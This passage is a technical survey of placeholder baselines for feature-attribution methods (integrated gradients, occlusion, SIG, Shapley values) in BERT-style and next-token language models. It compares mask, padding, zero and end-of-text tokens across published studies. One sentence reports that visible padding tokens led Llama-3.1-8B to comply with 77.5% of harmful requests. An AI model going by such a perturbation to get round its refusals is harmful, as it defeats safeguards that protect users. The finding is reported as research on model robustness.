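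Li and colleagues tried this on clinical data from US Alzheimer's centres. They had 300 complete patients and about 11,300 others in three groups, and they removed three different features from each group. Because they had removed the values themselves, they could compare the estimates with importance scores from complete data. The table gives the mean squared error for four kinds of model:

| Method | Ridge regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
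|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 complete patients only | 6.83 | 8.54 | 7.35 | 7.07 |
| All patients, mean imputation | 6.23 | 16.25 | 10.67 | 21.53 |
| FUSHAP | 1.03 | 3.25 | 2.79 | 1.79 |

For three of the four models, adding thousands of patients with imputed values to the 300 complete ones made the estimates worse. On air-quality data from Beijing, however, mean imputation did better than the complete site alone, though still worse than FUSHAP. Imputation distorts the ranking of the features less than the size of their scores. In the linear simulation, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.99 for mean imputation and 0.98 for FUSHAP, but in a strongly nonlinear one it was 0.86 for mean imputation and 0.94 for FUSHAP.

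FUSHAP needs a site that recorded every feature. When that site had only 100 patients, FUSHAP's regression overfitted and its estimates got worse. It estimates importance for a population, so a doctor can't use it to find out how a test that wasn't ordered affected one patient's prediction.

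## Which special token works best in text models trained with masking?

Unlike most models of tabular data, BERT and its relatives, such as RoBERTa and DistilBERT, have a learned token for hidden input, because their developers trained them to guess hidden words. This mask token usually works better than the padding token as a baseline for integrated gradients. It isn't the best choice for every model, though, and there are reasons to doubt that it is neutral.

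### Four candidates

A BERT classifier first learns to predict hidden words in a large body of text (pretraining), then learns a task such as classifying film reviews (fine-tuning). According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, pretraining usually selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. Of these, 80% become the mask token, 10% become a random token and 10% stay as they are. Mask tokens therefore fill about 12% of positions in pretraining, and normally none in fine-tuning.

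| Placeholder | What it stands for in training | Can other words attend to it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Nothing, as it belongs to no token | It never occurs |
| Padding token | Unused space in a short text | No, the attention mask hides it |
| Unknown token | A word or symbol outside the vocabulary | Yes |
| Mask token | A word to predict from context | Yes, in pretraining |

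A contributor to the forum thread *The (hidden) meaning behind the embedding of the padding token?* points out that the padding token's embedding normally has no effect on the other words. But if an explainer replaces a word with the padding token and leaves the attention mask unchanged, that position stays visible. Hugging Face's RoBERTa code makes every position visible unless the user supplies an attention mask.

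RoBERTa adds another complication because the same padding placeholder can produce two different inputs. If the model receives token IDs, it skips padding tokens when it numbers the positions. If it receives embeddings, it can't identify the padding, so it numbers every token. In "a truly dull film", replacing the ID of "truly" with the padding ID moves "dull" from position 3 to position 2, while inserting the padding embedding directly leaves "dull" in position 3.

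A zero embedding doesn't silence a position either. Hugging Face's code for BERT computes the input at each position as

LayerNorm(word embedding + position embedding + segment embedding)

BERT adds together a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, which indicates which of two texts the word belongs to. LayerNorm then rescales the sum to a standard size. If the word embedding is zero, the position and segment embeddings remain, and the rescaling makes their sum about as large as the input for a real word. Setting a token's number to zero is different from setting its embedding to zero, because token number 0 in BERT is the padding token.

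Researchers sometimes use different placeholders within one study. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) used a zero vector for integrated gradients and the mask token for occlusion, both on BERT. Any difference between the two sets of scores could come from the method or from the placeholder.

### Padding against mask

The main direct comparison of padding and mask tokens is by Enguehard, who tested three models on three collections of film reviews. For ordinary integrated gradients, the baseline was a text consisting of one token repeated. With DistilBERT on the SST2 reviews, replacing padding with mask improved the log-odds change from −0.954 to −1.96 and comprehensiveness from 0.251 to 0.445.

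Enguehard also introduced Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG), which changes only one word at a time. Here the token barely mattered: the log-odds change went from −1.993 to −2.02 and comprehensiveness from 0.466 to 0.473. These are the comprehensiveness results for all nine combinations (higher is better):

| Reviews | Model | Ordinary, padding | Ordinary, mask | SIG, padding | SIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
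| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
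| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Using the mask token instead of padding raised the average comprehensiveness of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.19 to 0.39, but that of SIG only from 0.39 to 0.41. Enguehard concludes that SIG is robust to the choice between these tokens. This is mostly right, although RoBERTa on IMDB did much better with the mask token and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes did better with padding.

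The log-odds figures are less reliable for this comparison. Enguehard also tested a method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient and uses no baseline. For BERT on SST2, this method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same in the mask and padding results, but its change in log-odds is −0.263 with mask and −0.454 with padding. The placeholder in the log-odds test probably changed along with the baseline. Comprehensiveness avoids this problem if the test deletes the top words, as it does in the design by Sanyal and Ren that Enguehard followed.

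The choice of token also reversed the ranking of two methods. Sanyal and Ren had argued that the straight path from a word to the padding token passes through points far from any real word's embedding. Their alternative, Discretized Integrated Gradients, follows a path through points close to real words. In Enguehard's tests, it had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in all nine combinations with padding, but lower in all nine with mask. Switching the baseline from padding to mask evidently helped more than changing the path.

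### Changing one word at a time

Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words together. Halfway along the path, every position holds a blend of a word and the placeholder, and Enguehard's concern is that such a text may have a very different meaning from the original. To score "dull" in "a truly dull film", SIG keeps the other three words fixed and moves only the third position from the mask token to "dull". Its score for number j in the embedding of word i is

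SIG(i, j) = (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ evaluated at x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾), dα

Here m is the embedding of the mask token, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text with only word i replaced by the mask token. Summing over j gives a score for word i, and dividing by the overall size of the scores puts scores from different texts on a similar scale.

Before that division, the word's score has a simple form. Integrated gradients is complete, so the numbers for word i add up to

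f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

This is the occlusion score with the mask token as the placeholder. The division doesn't change how the words within a text rank against each other, so SIG ranks them exactly as occlusion does, apart from errors in approximating the integral. With Enguehard's 50 points per word, a review of 25 words takes 1,250 gradient calculations, whereas occlusion takes 26 runs of the model. SIG took about five days to score 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT. Enguehard didn't include occlusion in the comparison, but it should give nearly the same results with far less computation.

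This also helps explain why SIG depends less on the token. With ordinary integrated gradients, a 25-word review starts as 25 placeholders, and the method measures many slopes on texts that are mostly placeholder. With SIG, 24 of the 25 words are always real, so an odd embedding in one position has less influence.

The choice of placeholder also doesn't affect the ranking of words if it shifts every score equally. For example, if a padding token lowers the output by 0.05 more than a mask token does, whichever word it replaces, every word's occlusion score is 0.05 higher with padding. The three tests depend only on which words rank highest, so their results don't change either. The ranking can change if the effect varies with the position or the neighbouring words, which may have happened with RoBERTa on IMDB.

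The disadvantage is that SIG's scores don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real text and on an all-mask text. For BERT on SST2, the discrepancy was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

### What does the model output for a text of placeholders?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output on the real input. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, checked this by running a model on texts consisting only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens:

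| Output for a text of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens only | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens only | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For texts of 25 tokens or more, the all-mask text meets the criterion and the all-padding text clearly fails it. The two hardly differ for a single token, so neither token gives very short texts a near-zero baseline.

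A near-zero output is useful, but a baseline can produce one and still contain information. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until the model's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attribution scores could contain artefacts of those changes. A text of 100 mask tokens is also unlike anything in BERT's pretraining, where mask tokens fill about an eighth of the positions.

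Sinha Roy and Kundu used the mask token in their method, which chooses real words near evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. For DistilBERT on SST2, its comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.301 for Sanyal and Ren's method and 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. But the figures for ordinary integrated gradients match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison changes both the token and the path. Enguehard got 0.445 from ordinary integrated gradients with the mask token on the same reviews, so the new path may not have helped.

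### Does training change the padding embedding?

Enguehard prefers the mask token to the padding token, as do Sinha Roy and Kundu, but their reasons are incompatible. Enguehard writes that the padding embedding is untrained, a vector of zeros that could lie close to the embedding of a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that the padding token performs badly because training updates its embedding.

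The models' code shows how both ideas arose. PyText, a library of text models, sets RoBERTa's padding embedding to zero before pretraining. Hugging Face's BERT code marks the padding token with a setting called padding_idx, which stops its embedding from receiving gradients when the model looks it up as an input. Enguehard would be right if the embedding could be trained only through these input lookups.

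But BERT is one of the models that use the same matrix twice, to read tokens and to predict them, so even unused tokens receive gradients. A comment in the code states that the output weights are the same as the input embeddings, and Hugging Face's documentation lists this sharing as the default. If h is the vector from which the model predicts a hidden word, the gradient at the output for the embedding e(v) of token v is

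∂L/∂e(v) = (p(v) − y(v)) · h

where p(v) is the probability that the model assigns to v, and y(v) is 1 if v is the right answer and 0 otherwise. For the padding token y is always 0, but p is never exactly 0. Each training step therefore pushes the padding embedding slightly away from h, until the model gives it so little probability that the updates become negligible.

The forum thread *What happens when we don't set padding_idx?* includes a small experiment showing that the setting doesn't block this second use. The experiment uses a matrix of four embeddings, one marked as padding, and computes a gradient from the matrix directly instead of through a lookup. After one training step, the padding embedding had moved from 0 to −0.1 in every position.

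The released BERT model has a non-zero padding embedding. In *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?*, a user prints its values, which begin −0.0102, −0.0614 and −0.0264. The thread attributes them to the shared matrix, on the grounds that the next token to predict could be padding. Padding doesn't have to be the correct answer, though, because wrong answers also receive gradients. The values alone don't prove that training changed the embedding, since Google's original BERT code starts embeddings at random numbers. The shared matrix is stronger evidence that it did.

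So Sinha Roy and Kundu are right that pretraining changes the padding embedding, and Enguehard is wrong to describe it as all zeros. Fine-tuning a classifier with this code doesn't change the embedding, except through any weight decay, because a classifier doesn't predict words. Enguehard's underlying worry is still justified, because training teaches the model that padding is never the right prediction but not how to handle a visible padding token in the middle of a sentence.

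### A test with known answers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested placeholders on models where they knew which words were important. They added invented tokens to some of the training texts and made those tokens determine the label. In the simplest case, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In harder cases, the label depended on a combination of two tokens or on their order.

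BERT models trained on these texts had at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts containing the tokens. Models trained on the original texts had 50%, so nothing else in the test texts could have revealed the label. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the inserted tokens that an attribution method ranked at the top. For integrated gradients on BERT, the averages over three datasets and three types of shortcut are:

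| Baseline | Explaining the raw output | Explaining the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Padding token | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Mask token | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The mask token is clearly the best baseline if the explainer uses the raw output, before the model converts it to a probability. With probabilities, it is only slightly better than the zero baseline, and on a dataset of toxic comments it was worse. Padding was the worst baseline on average, although it was the best on the simplest shortcut in SST2.

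The unknown token did better than the mask token in LIME, which hides many random subsets of words. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, the average precision was 0.83 for the unknown token and 0.78 for the mask token. Deleting the words did worse on average than using either token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown token benefits from fine-tuning, where it stands for unfamiliar words and also replaces random words. The mask token doesn't occur in fine-tuning, so the classifier has been trained on it less.

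This explanation is plausible, so it makes sense to check how the developer fine-tuned a model before choosing between the two tokens. But the figures come from a single run of each model, so small differences mean little. Bastings and colleagues also found that the best method for BERT needed no placeholder. It used the length of the gradient at each word of the real text, and its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine cases. Gradient length is always positive, though, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

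### A model that did better with zeros

The clearest evidence against the mask token comes from *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025). They used integrated gradients to explain BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that estimates how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on setting and achieving goals. They compared four baselines: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the mean of all RoBERTa's input embeddings. The tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text kept their own embeddings.

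The comparison covered 4,735 texts: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from IMDB reviews, sentences from women's accounts of verbal abuse, and very short tweets. The mask token had the worst comprehensiveness on all four datasets, and the worst sufficiency when only a small share of the words counted as "top". The differences were small but statistically significant. Zeros, padding and the mean performed about equally well.

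Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros because the model's output on an all-zero text was also closest to zero at nearly all lengths. The mask token's output was steady but further from zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu had found that the mask token met their criterion better than padding did, but here it was no longer the best choice by that criterion. A developer can check how close each baseline's output is to zero for any model by running it on texts made up only of placeholders. But this check didn't predict which baseline would find the important words. The mean embedding had the highest baseline outputs, yet it matched zeros on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

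Enguehard's RoBERTa classifiers did much better with mask than with padding, so RoBERTa can't be the whole explanation. The studies differ in at least two other ways. BERTAgent produces a number on a scale from negative to positive agency, whereas Enguehard's models choose between two classes. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of their scores, so a word that strongly lowered the estimate counted as important. No experiment has separated these possibilities.

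SIG didn't do better than ordinary integrated gradients on BERTAgent either, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues ran both methods with zeros, and used only 50 points per word for SIG on the longer texts because of the computation required.

### Is the mask token neutral?

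Enguehard argues that because the mask token replaces random words in training, its embedding should ideally be equally close to every word. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the missing word from the rest of the sentence, and the mask token only has to signal that a word is missing. This doesn't directly train the embedding to be equally close to every word.

This matters most for occlusion and SIG, which leave the context in place. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being favourable if a certain adjective is positive and 0.55 if it is negative, and the rest of the review makes a positive adjective 90% likely. If the model's output for the mask token is an average over the words likely to appear there, it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91, and the real adjective, "wonderful", scores only 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04. If positive and negative adjectives are equally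 common overall, a placeholder that stood for an average adjective regardless of context would give 0.75, and "wonderful" would score 0.20.

The lower score correctly measures what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, as RuleNet's MASKED embedding does for a column in a table. But a reader may think it means the model made little use of "wonderful". A classifier also may not average in this way, because fine-tuning could have changed how it responds to the mask token.

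In ordinary integrated gradients, an all-mask baseline gives the model no words from which to infer the hidden ones, so the problem is smaller at the start of the path and returns as the real words emerge. Pretraining is therefore a better argument for the mask token when it hides one word in 25 than when it hides all 25, yet Enguehard found by far the larger gains when all 25 were hidden. This is probably because 25 padding tokens disturb the model much more than one does, which leaves more room for improvement.

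De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use none of the existing tokens. They object that a zero vector is only neutral if zero happens to carry no information in the model's embedding space. Their method, DiffMask, learns a placeholder vector b and replaces each word's embedding xᵢ with

zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b

where zᵢ is 1 for a word to keep and 0 for a word to hide. A second network chooses the words to hide. Training adjusts this network and b together, so that they hide as many words as possible while the output stays close to the original.

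The vector b therefore suits the finished classifier, including any changes from fine-tuning. But it is meant to preserve predictions, which isn't quite the same as being neutral. For example, if most reviews in the data are favourable, a slightly favourable b might let the method hide more words.

The case for the mask token is stronger when a model's final task is the same masked prediction it was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token's embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients on a model trained with masking, and argues that each path from baseline to input then follows a direction the model has learned to interpret. The paper notes that models that only predict the next token have no such trained baseline.

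## What can replace a token in language models that have no mask token?

GPT-2, Llama and most other models that generate text learn only to predict the next token. Their training loss depends on the probability that the model gives each token of a real text after reading the tokens before it:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The earlier positions always hold real tokens. No training example contains a marked gap, so no token comes to stand for a hidden word. Training passages do often begin in the middle of a document, with the preceding text missing, so a prompt with its start cut off resembles the training data more than a prompt with a gap in the middle.

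Explainers usually score the tokens of a prompt by their effect on a continuation. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The occlusion score of token i is then

score(i) = log p(continuation | prompt) − log p(continuation | prompt with token i hidden)

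A score of 0.7 means that hiding the token halves the probability of the continuation. There are several ways to hide it:

| Substitute | Length of the input | Positions of later tokens | What later tokens can attend to in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Same | Same | A vector that belongs to no token |
| Visible padding token | Same | Same | A token that the attention mask normally hides |
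| End-of-text token | Same | Same | A sign that a document has ended |
| Attention mask | Same | Depends on the software | Nothing |
| Deletion | Shorter | Lower | Nothing |
| Ordinary text | May change | May change | Real words |

The last token of the prompt needs separate treatment, because the model predicts the first word of the continuation from the vector at that position. If a placeholder replaces "include", the model predicts what follows the placeholder, and if the explainer deletes "include", the model predicts what follows "interests". An attention mask doesn't hide the last token, since its embedding still feeds into the vector used for the prediction.

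### Zero embeddings

GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each word embedding, as BERT does, so a zeroed word still leaves its position behind. Llama models encode positions inside the attention calculation instead, and a zeroed word enters the first layer as a true zero vector. Even so, it doesn't behave like a missing word. Attention gives token j the weight

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ measures how well token j matches what the current position is looking for. A zero vector has s = 0, and exp(0) = 1, so it takes a share of the attention and contributes nothing in return. Suppose a position attends to two words with s = 1 and s = 0, and to a third word that we have zeroed. The weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If an attention mask removed the third word, the other two would get 0.73 and 0.27. The zero embedding therefore weakens the information from the other words by about a fifth.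 In later layers the effect is harder to predict, because the zeroed position has by then gathered information from earlier tokens.

A zero baseline causes a further problem for integrated gradients. Llama-type models rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so a word embedding at a tenth of its length can give that layer nearly the same input as the full embedding. Much of the change in the model's output then happens close to the baseline, where an approximation with a limited number of points can miss it.

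This may explain a result from Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, who built classifiers for multiple-choice questions from the language models SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B. They scored tokens by their effect on the model's uncertainty about its chosen answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In four artificial test cases, the sum of the scores computed from a zero baseline differed from the correct total by a median of 0.64. With ordinary training prompts as baselines, the median error was 0.065. The ranking of the tokens hardly changed when the researchers drew more samples (the rank correlation was 0.98), so the ranking could be stable even when the scores were wrong.

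Occlusion with zeros did better. On 100 medical exam questions per model, zeroing the highest-scoring token changed the uncertainty by 0.038 more than zeroing a random token in SmolLM3, and by 0.045 more in Llama 2. The random tokens get the same zero vector, so any disturbance equal for all tokens cancels out. Zeros can evidently help separate influential tokens from average ones in these models, although the differences are small.

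### Padding that the model can see

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when an attention mask fails to hide padding. They put 1 to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and set the mask so the model treated them as real input. They tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

Padding changed the models' internal activations most in the two Llama 2 models and the two smallest Qwen models, as measured by the similarity between each layer's vectors with and without padding on 128 prompts. With four or more padding tokens, both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B gave drastically worse answers to another 128 questions. The Gemma models kept answering well at every padding size, and some of their quality scores improved.

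Padding also changed Llama-3.1-8B's social bias on a standard test, but in no consistent direction. Age bias tended to fall as padding increased. Bias about physical appearance, on questions without enough information for an answer, rose as padding increased to 16 tokens, then fell with more. The model refused most harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens but complied with 77.5% of them with 128.

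Two of their examples show how irregular the effects can be. In one, the researchers asked Llama-2-7B whether it was human. In the other, they told Llama-3.1-8B that a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a cab, and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, because the text doesn't include that information.

| Padding tokens | Llama-2-7B: "Are you a human?" | Llama-3.1-8B: who was uncomfortable? |
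|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal answer | The grandfather |
| 1 | Normal answer | Can't be determined |
| 2 | Normal answer | Can't be determined |
| 4 | Normal answer | The grandfather |
| 8 | Empty answer | The grandfather |
| 16 | Gibberish | The grandson |
| 32 | Gibberish | The grandfather |
| 64 | Gibberish | The grandfather |
| 128 | Gibberish | Can't be determined |

Ordinary occlusion inserts one padding token at a time, and the Llama 2 model kept working with that in this example. Computing Shapley values requires the model's output with half the tokens hidden on average. For an 18-token prompt, that means about nine padding tokens, which is past the point where the Llama 2 models broke down. But these figures don't transfer directly to occlusion, because Himelstein and colleagues added padding in front of a complete prompt, whereas an explainer replaces words inside it. Padding at the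 front also displaces the token that marks the start of the text, and many models give that token a lot of attention.

Padding can also enter through the baseline. Integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input position by position, so the two must have the same length. Achara and colleagues tested what this does with four pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a medical test result. To use the prompt without the result as the baseline, they had to line up the matching words and fill the unmatched positions with padding. They then compared the effect of the test result on the model's uncertainty before and after this preparation:

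| Pair | Both prompts processed normally | With the prepared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 |

In the first pair, the test result reduced the uncertainty by almost half the scale, but integrated gradients explained an increase of 0.003. Its scores added up to that increase almost exactly, so a completeness check would have passed. The alignment could also drop or repeat words, so padding may not be the only cause. An explainer can detect the problem by running the model on the baseline prompt before and after preparing it.

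### The end-of-text token

Many next-token models have no padding token, so developers often use the end-of-text token instead, as Captum's tutorial for Llama 2 does. This is harmless as long as an attention mask hides the padding. But an end-of-text token that the mask doesn't hide has its own meaning, because in pretraining it typically separates one document from the next, and the two are usually unrelated.

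Suppose we replace "lawyer" in the prompt about Dave with the end-of-text token. The model may respond as if one document had ended after "FL and is a" and a new one had begun with "His personal interests include". It would then make less use of everything before the break, so the score for "lawyer" would include part of the effect of "Palm Coast". Unlike a zero embedding, the end-of-text token appears in the training data, but there it marks boundaries between documents rather than hidden words.

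### Attention masks and deletion

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) hides tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer. Blocking attention in only some layers wouldn't be enough, because a later token could attend to the hidden one in an unblocked layer and pass its information on. The paper applies the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

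Their aim was to avoid running the model many times for each new text. A transformer has many attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave every head a coefficient θ and scored a part of the input by

score = Σ over heads of θ(head) · attention that the head pays to this part

To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 texts, masked a new random half of each text's tokens 32 times, and fitted the scores to the changes in the output. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text requires no occlusion. The scores matched the quality of methods that hide parts of each new text dozens of times. The final formula contains no placeholder, but the scores still depend on how tokens were hidden during fitting, because the coefficients predict the effect of hiding a token with an attention mask. Another substitute might have led to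 different coefficients.

Whether a masked token still takes up a position depends on the software. If a user calls a model directly, Hugging Face's library normally numbers every token, including masked ones, so the tokens on either side of a masked token stay two positions apart. The library's text-generation function normally counts only unmasked tokens, so the position number of every later token drops by one. For a next-token model, this is equivalent to deleting the masked token, because no other position attends to it.

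Neither version inserts an unfamiliar vector, which is an advantage over zeros and padding, but the remaining words may no longer form a sentence. Captum's *Interpretable Input*, the documentation for the library's text tools, describes a class that lets users mark words or phrases in a template and deletes them by default. Deleting "lawyer" from the example leaves "is a . His personal interests include", and deleting "Dave" leaves the first sentence without a subject. The library's tutorial warns that such prompts may be out of distribution.

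Deletion works better with larger units. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four example reviews, each labelled positive or negative, before asking it to classify a new review. Deleting one example leaves a normal prompt with three, so each example's score compares two realistic prompts. Each example made the model less confident that a favourable review was positive. The largest reduction, 0.275, came from the only example with a positive label.

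### Ordinary text as a replacement

Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context, such as another city for "Palm Coast". They warn that deleting words or replacing them with padding tokens may take the input outside the natural distribution of text. When they computed Shapley values using replacements drawn from lists of alternatives, "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. Relative to the alternatives, the city made golf about 2.9 times as likely and hiking less than half as likely.

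These scores depend on the list of replacements. Captum's tutorial replaces "Dave" and "His" together, to avoid a mismatched pronoun, and draws from two women's names (Sarah and Rachel) and two men's (John and Martin). If the model responded only to gender, half of the draws would change nothing, and the score would be half of what a list of only women's names would give. The tutorial also replaces the city and state together, because "Seattle, FL" doesn't exist. Four names, two cities and five occupations make 40 combinations, but the tutorial averages over only three trials, so its scores could vary noticeably from run to run.

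Replacement words can also change the length of the prompt. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Palm" into two pieces, so "Palm Coast" takes up at least three positions, and a city name with fewer tokens would shift the rest of the sentence to earlier positions. This is a problem for integrated gradients, which requires a baseline of the same length as the input, but it matters little for occlusion, which uses only the model's output.

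### Token number 0

When users score individual tokens, Captum's default of zero is a token ID: the library replaces the hidden token's ID with 0 and leaves the length unchanged. The documentation says that 0 is commonly the unknown token, and a comment in Captum's source code says "usually UNK". This is true of Llama 2, but not of several other widely used models:

| Tokenizer | Token number 0 | Token in the role of "unknown" |
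|---|---|---|
| BERT | Padding token | A separate unknown token |
| Llama 2 | Unknown token | The same token |
| GPT-2 | "!" | End-of-text token |
| Llama 3 | "!" | None |

With GPT-2 or Llama 3, the default therefore replaces each word with an exclamation mark. If we hide "great" in "The film was great!", the model receives "The film was!!", which still sounds enthusiastic, so the score for "great" may be too low. The real exclamation mark scores exactly 0 because it is replaced with itself.

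Even in Llama 2, the unknown token is a doubtful choice. The tokenizer splits unfamiliar characters into bytes, so ordinary text almost never produces an unknown token, and its embedding has probably had very little training. The earlier evidence that the unknown token worked well in BERT came from classifiers fine-tuned on inputs that contained it, so that evidence doesn't apply to Llama 2.

The newest version listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* is 0.8.0. Its release notes include several improvements for language models but no change to this default. Users can set a different token.

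Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text-generation models, has used the unknown token by default. A maintainer said this in a GitHub thread started by the user JanAthmer, who had failed to set a baseline of 0, and added that users couldn't yet change the default. GPT-2's unknown token is its end-of-text token. The two libraries' defaults could therefore give different scores for the same GPT-2 prediction, because Inseq compares each word with the end-of-text token and the other library compares it with an exclamation mark.

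A default can also affect scientific conclusions. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, tested whether attribution scores from GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2 could predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. Scores from two methods that use only the gradient at the real text predicted it better than scores from integrated gradients or from erasure, which hides or removes words. Rahimi and colleagues describe integrated gradients as starting from a baseline such as a zero vector, but they used Captum's default baseline, which is most likely the embedding of token 0, and that embedding is not a vector of zeros.

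They also measured how much each layer contributes to a prediction, using a baseline in which every token ID was 0. That ID is an exclamation mark in GPT-2 and in Phi-2, whose vocabulary builds on GPT-2's, and the unknown token in Llama 2. The robustness checks they tabulate leave out some layers or brain regions but keep the same baseline. The experiment therefore can't show whether integrated gradients did worse at predicting brain activity because of the method or because of the baseline.

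### A model that learns what "hidden" means

A developer who controls the training can avoid the problem by training the model with a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model that generates text by filling in mask tokens. For each block of training text, the software draws a number t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The model learns to recover the original tokens.

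BERT's pretraining masks only a small part of each text, but Steerling was trained on blocks with anything from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked. An all-mask baseline is therefore closer to Steerling's training data than to BERT's, at least for short prompts. Longer prompts span several blocks, each with its own masking level t. Since t is above 0.9 in one block out of ten, only one in a thousand three-block texts has t above 0.9 in every block.

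Guide Labs calls an attribution score valid only if the model was trained on, or explicitly prepared for, the kind of change the explainer makes to the input. Plain occlusion, which replaces a token with Steerling's mask token, meets this condition. Integrated gradients, the method Guide Labs uses for input tokens, meets it only in part, because it follows a path from the mask embedding to a word's embedding. In training, each position holds either the mask token or a real token, never a blend of the two, so only the ends of that path occur in training, although Guide Labs treats the whole path as if it did.

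Guide Labs also argues that zero embeddings and padding tokens are out of distribution for next-token models. This is true of standard training, and the consequences can be serious, as when Llama 2 broke down with visible padding. But scores based on these replacements are not necessarily wrong. The Gemma models still worked with 128 padding tokens, and zeroing distinguished influential tokens from random ones in Llama 2. Guide Labs offers little evidence on the size of the error, because its four interpretability metrics all concern the concepts inside the model rather than the scores of input tokens.

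Occlusion can still meet the validity condition in next-token models. Replacing Palm Coast with Seattle in a prompt, or removing one example from a prompt, leaves ordinary text. But these models have no valid way to hide a single word without choosing an alternative to it. Steerling's mask token provides one, although a predictable word can still get a low score, as in BERT.

This approach requires a model trained for it from the start. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its users must still choose the right placeholder, because the mask token is number 100,280 in the vocabulary and number 0 is again an exclamation mark.

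## How far does the placeholder itself shift predictions, and what reduces the shift?

Visible padding made Llama 2 produce gibberish, but a placeholder usually does subtler damage by pushing a model's predictions in one direction. For example, a classifier of brain scans may predict "healthy" more often when black squares cover part of each scan, even if the tumour is still in view. This missingness bias affects the attribution scores because the explainer computes them from the shifted predictions.

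Researchers have tried four remedies: filling the gap with plausible values, training the model on occluded inputs, using a model that can ignore an input, and correcting the outputs afterwards. All of them can reduce the shift, but they can also change what the scores measure.

### Measuring the shift

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compare how often a classifier predicts each class with and without occlusion:

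missingness bias = Σ over classes c of q(c) · log[ q(c) / p(c) ]

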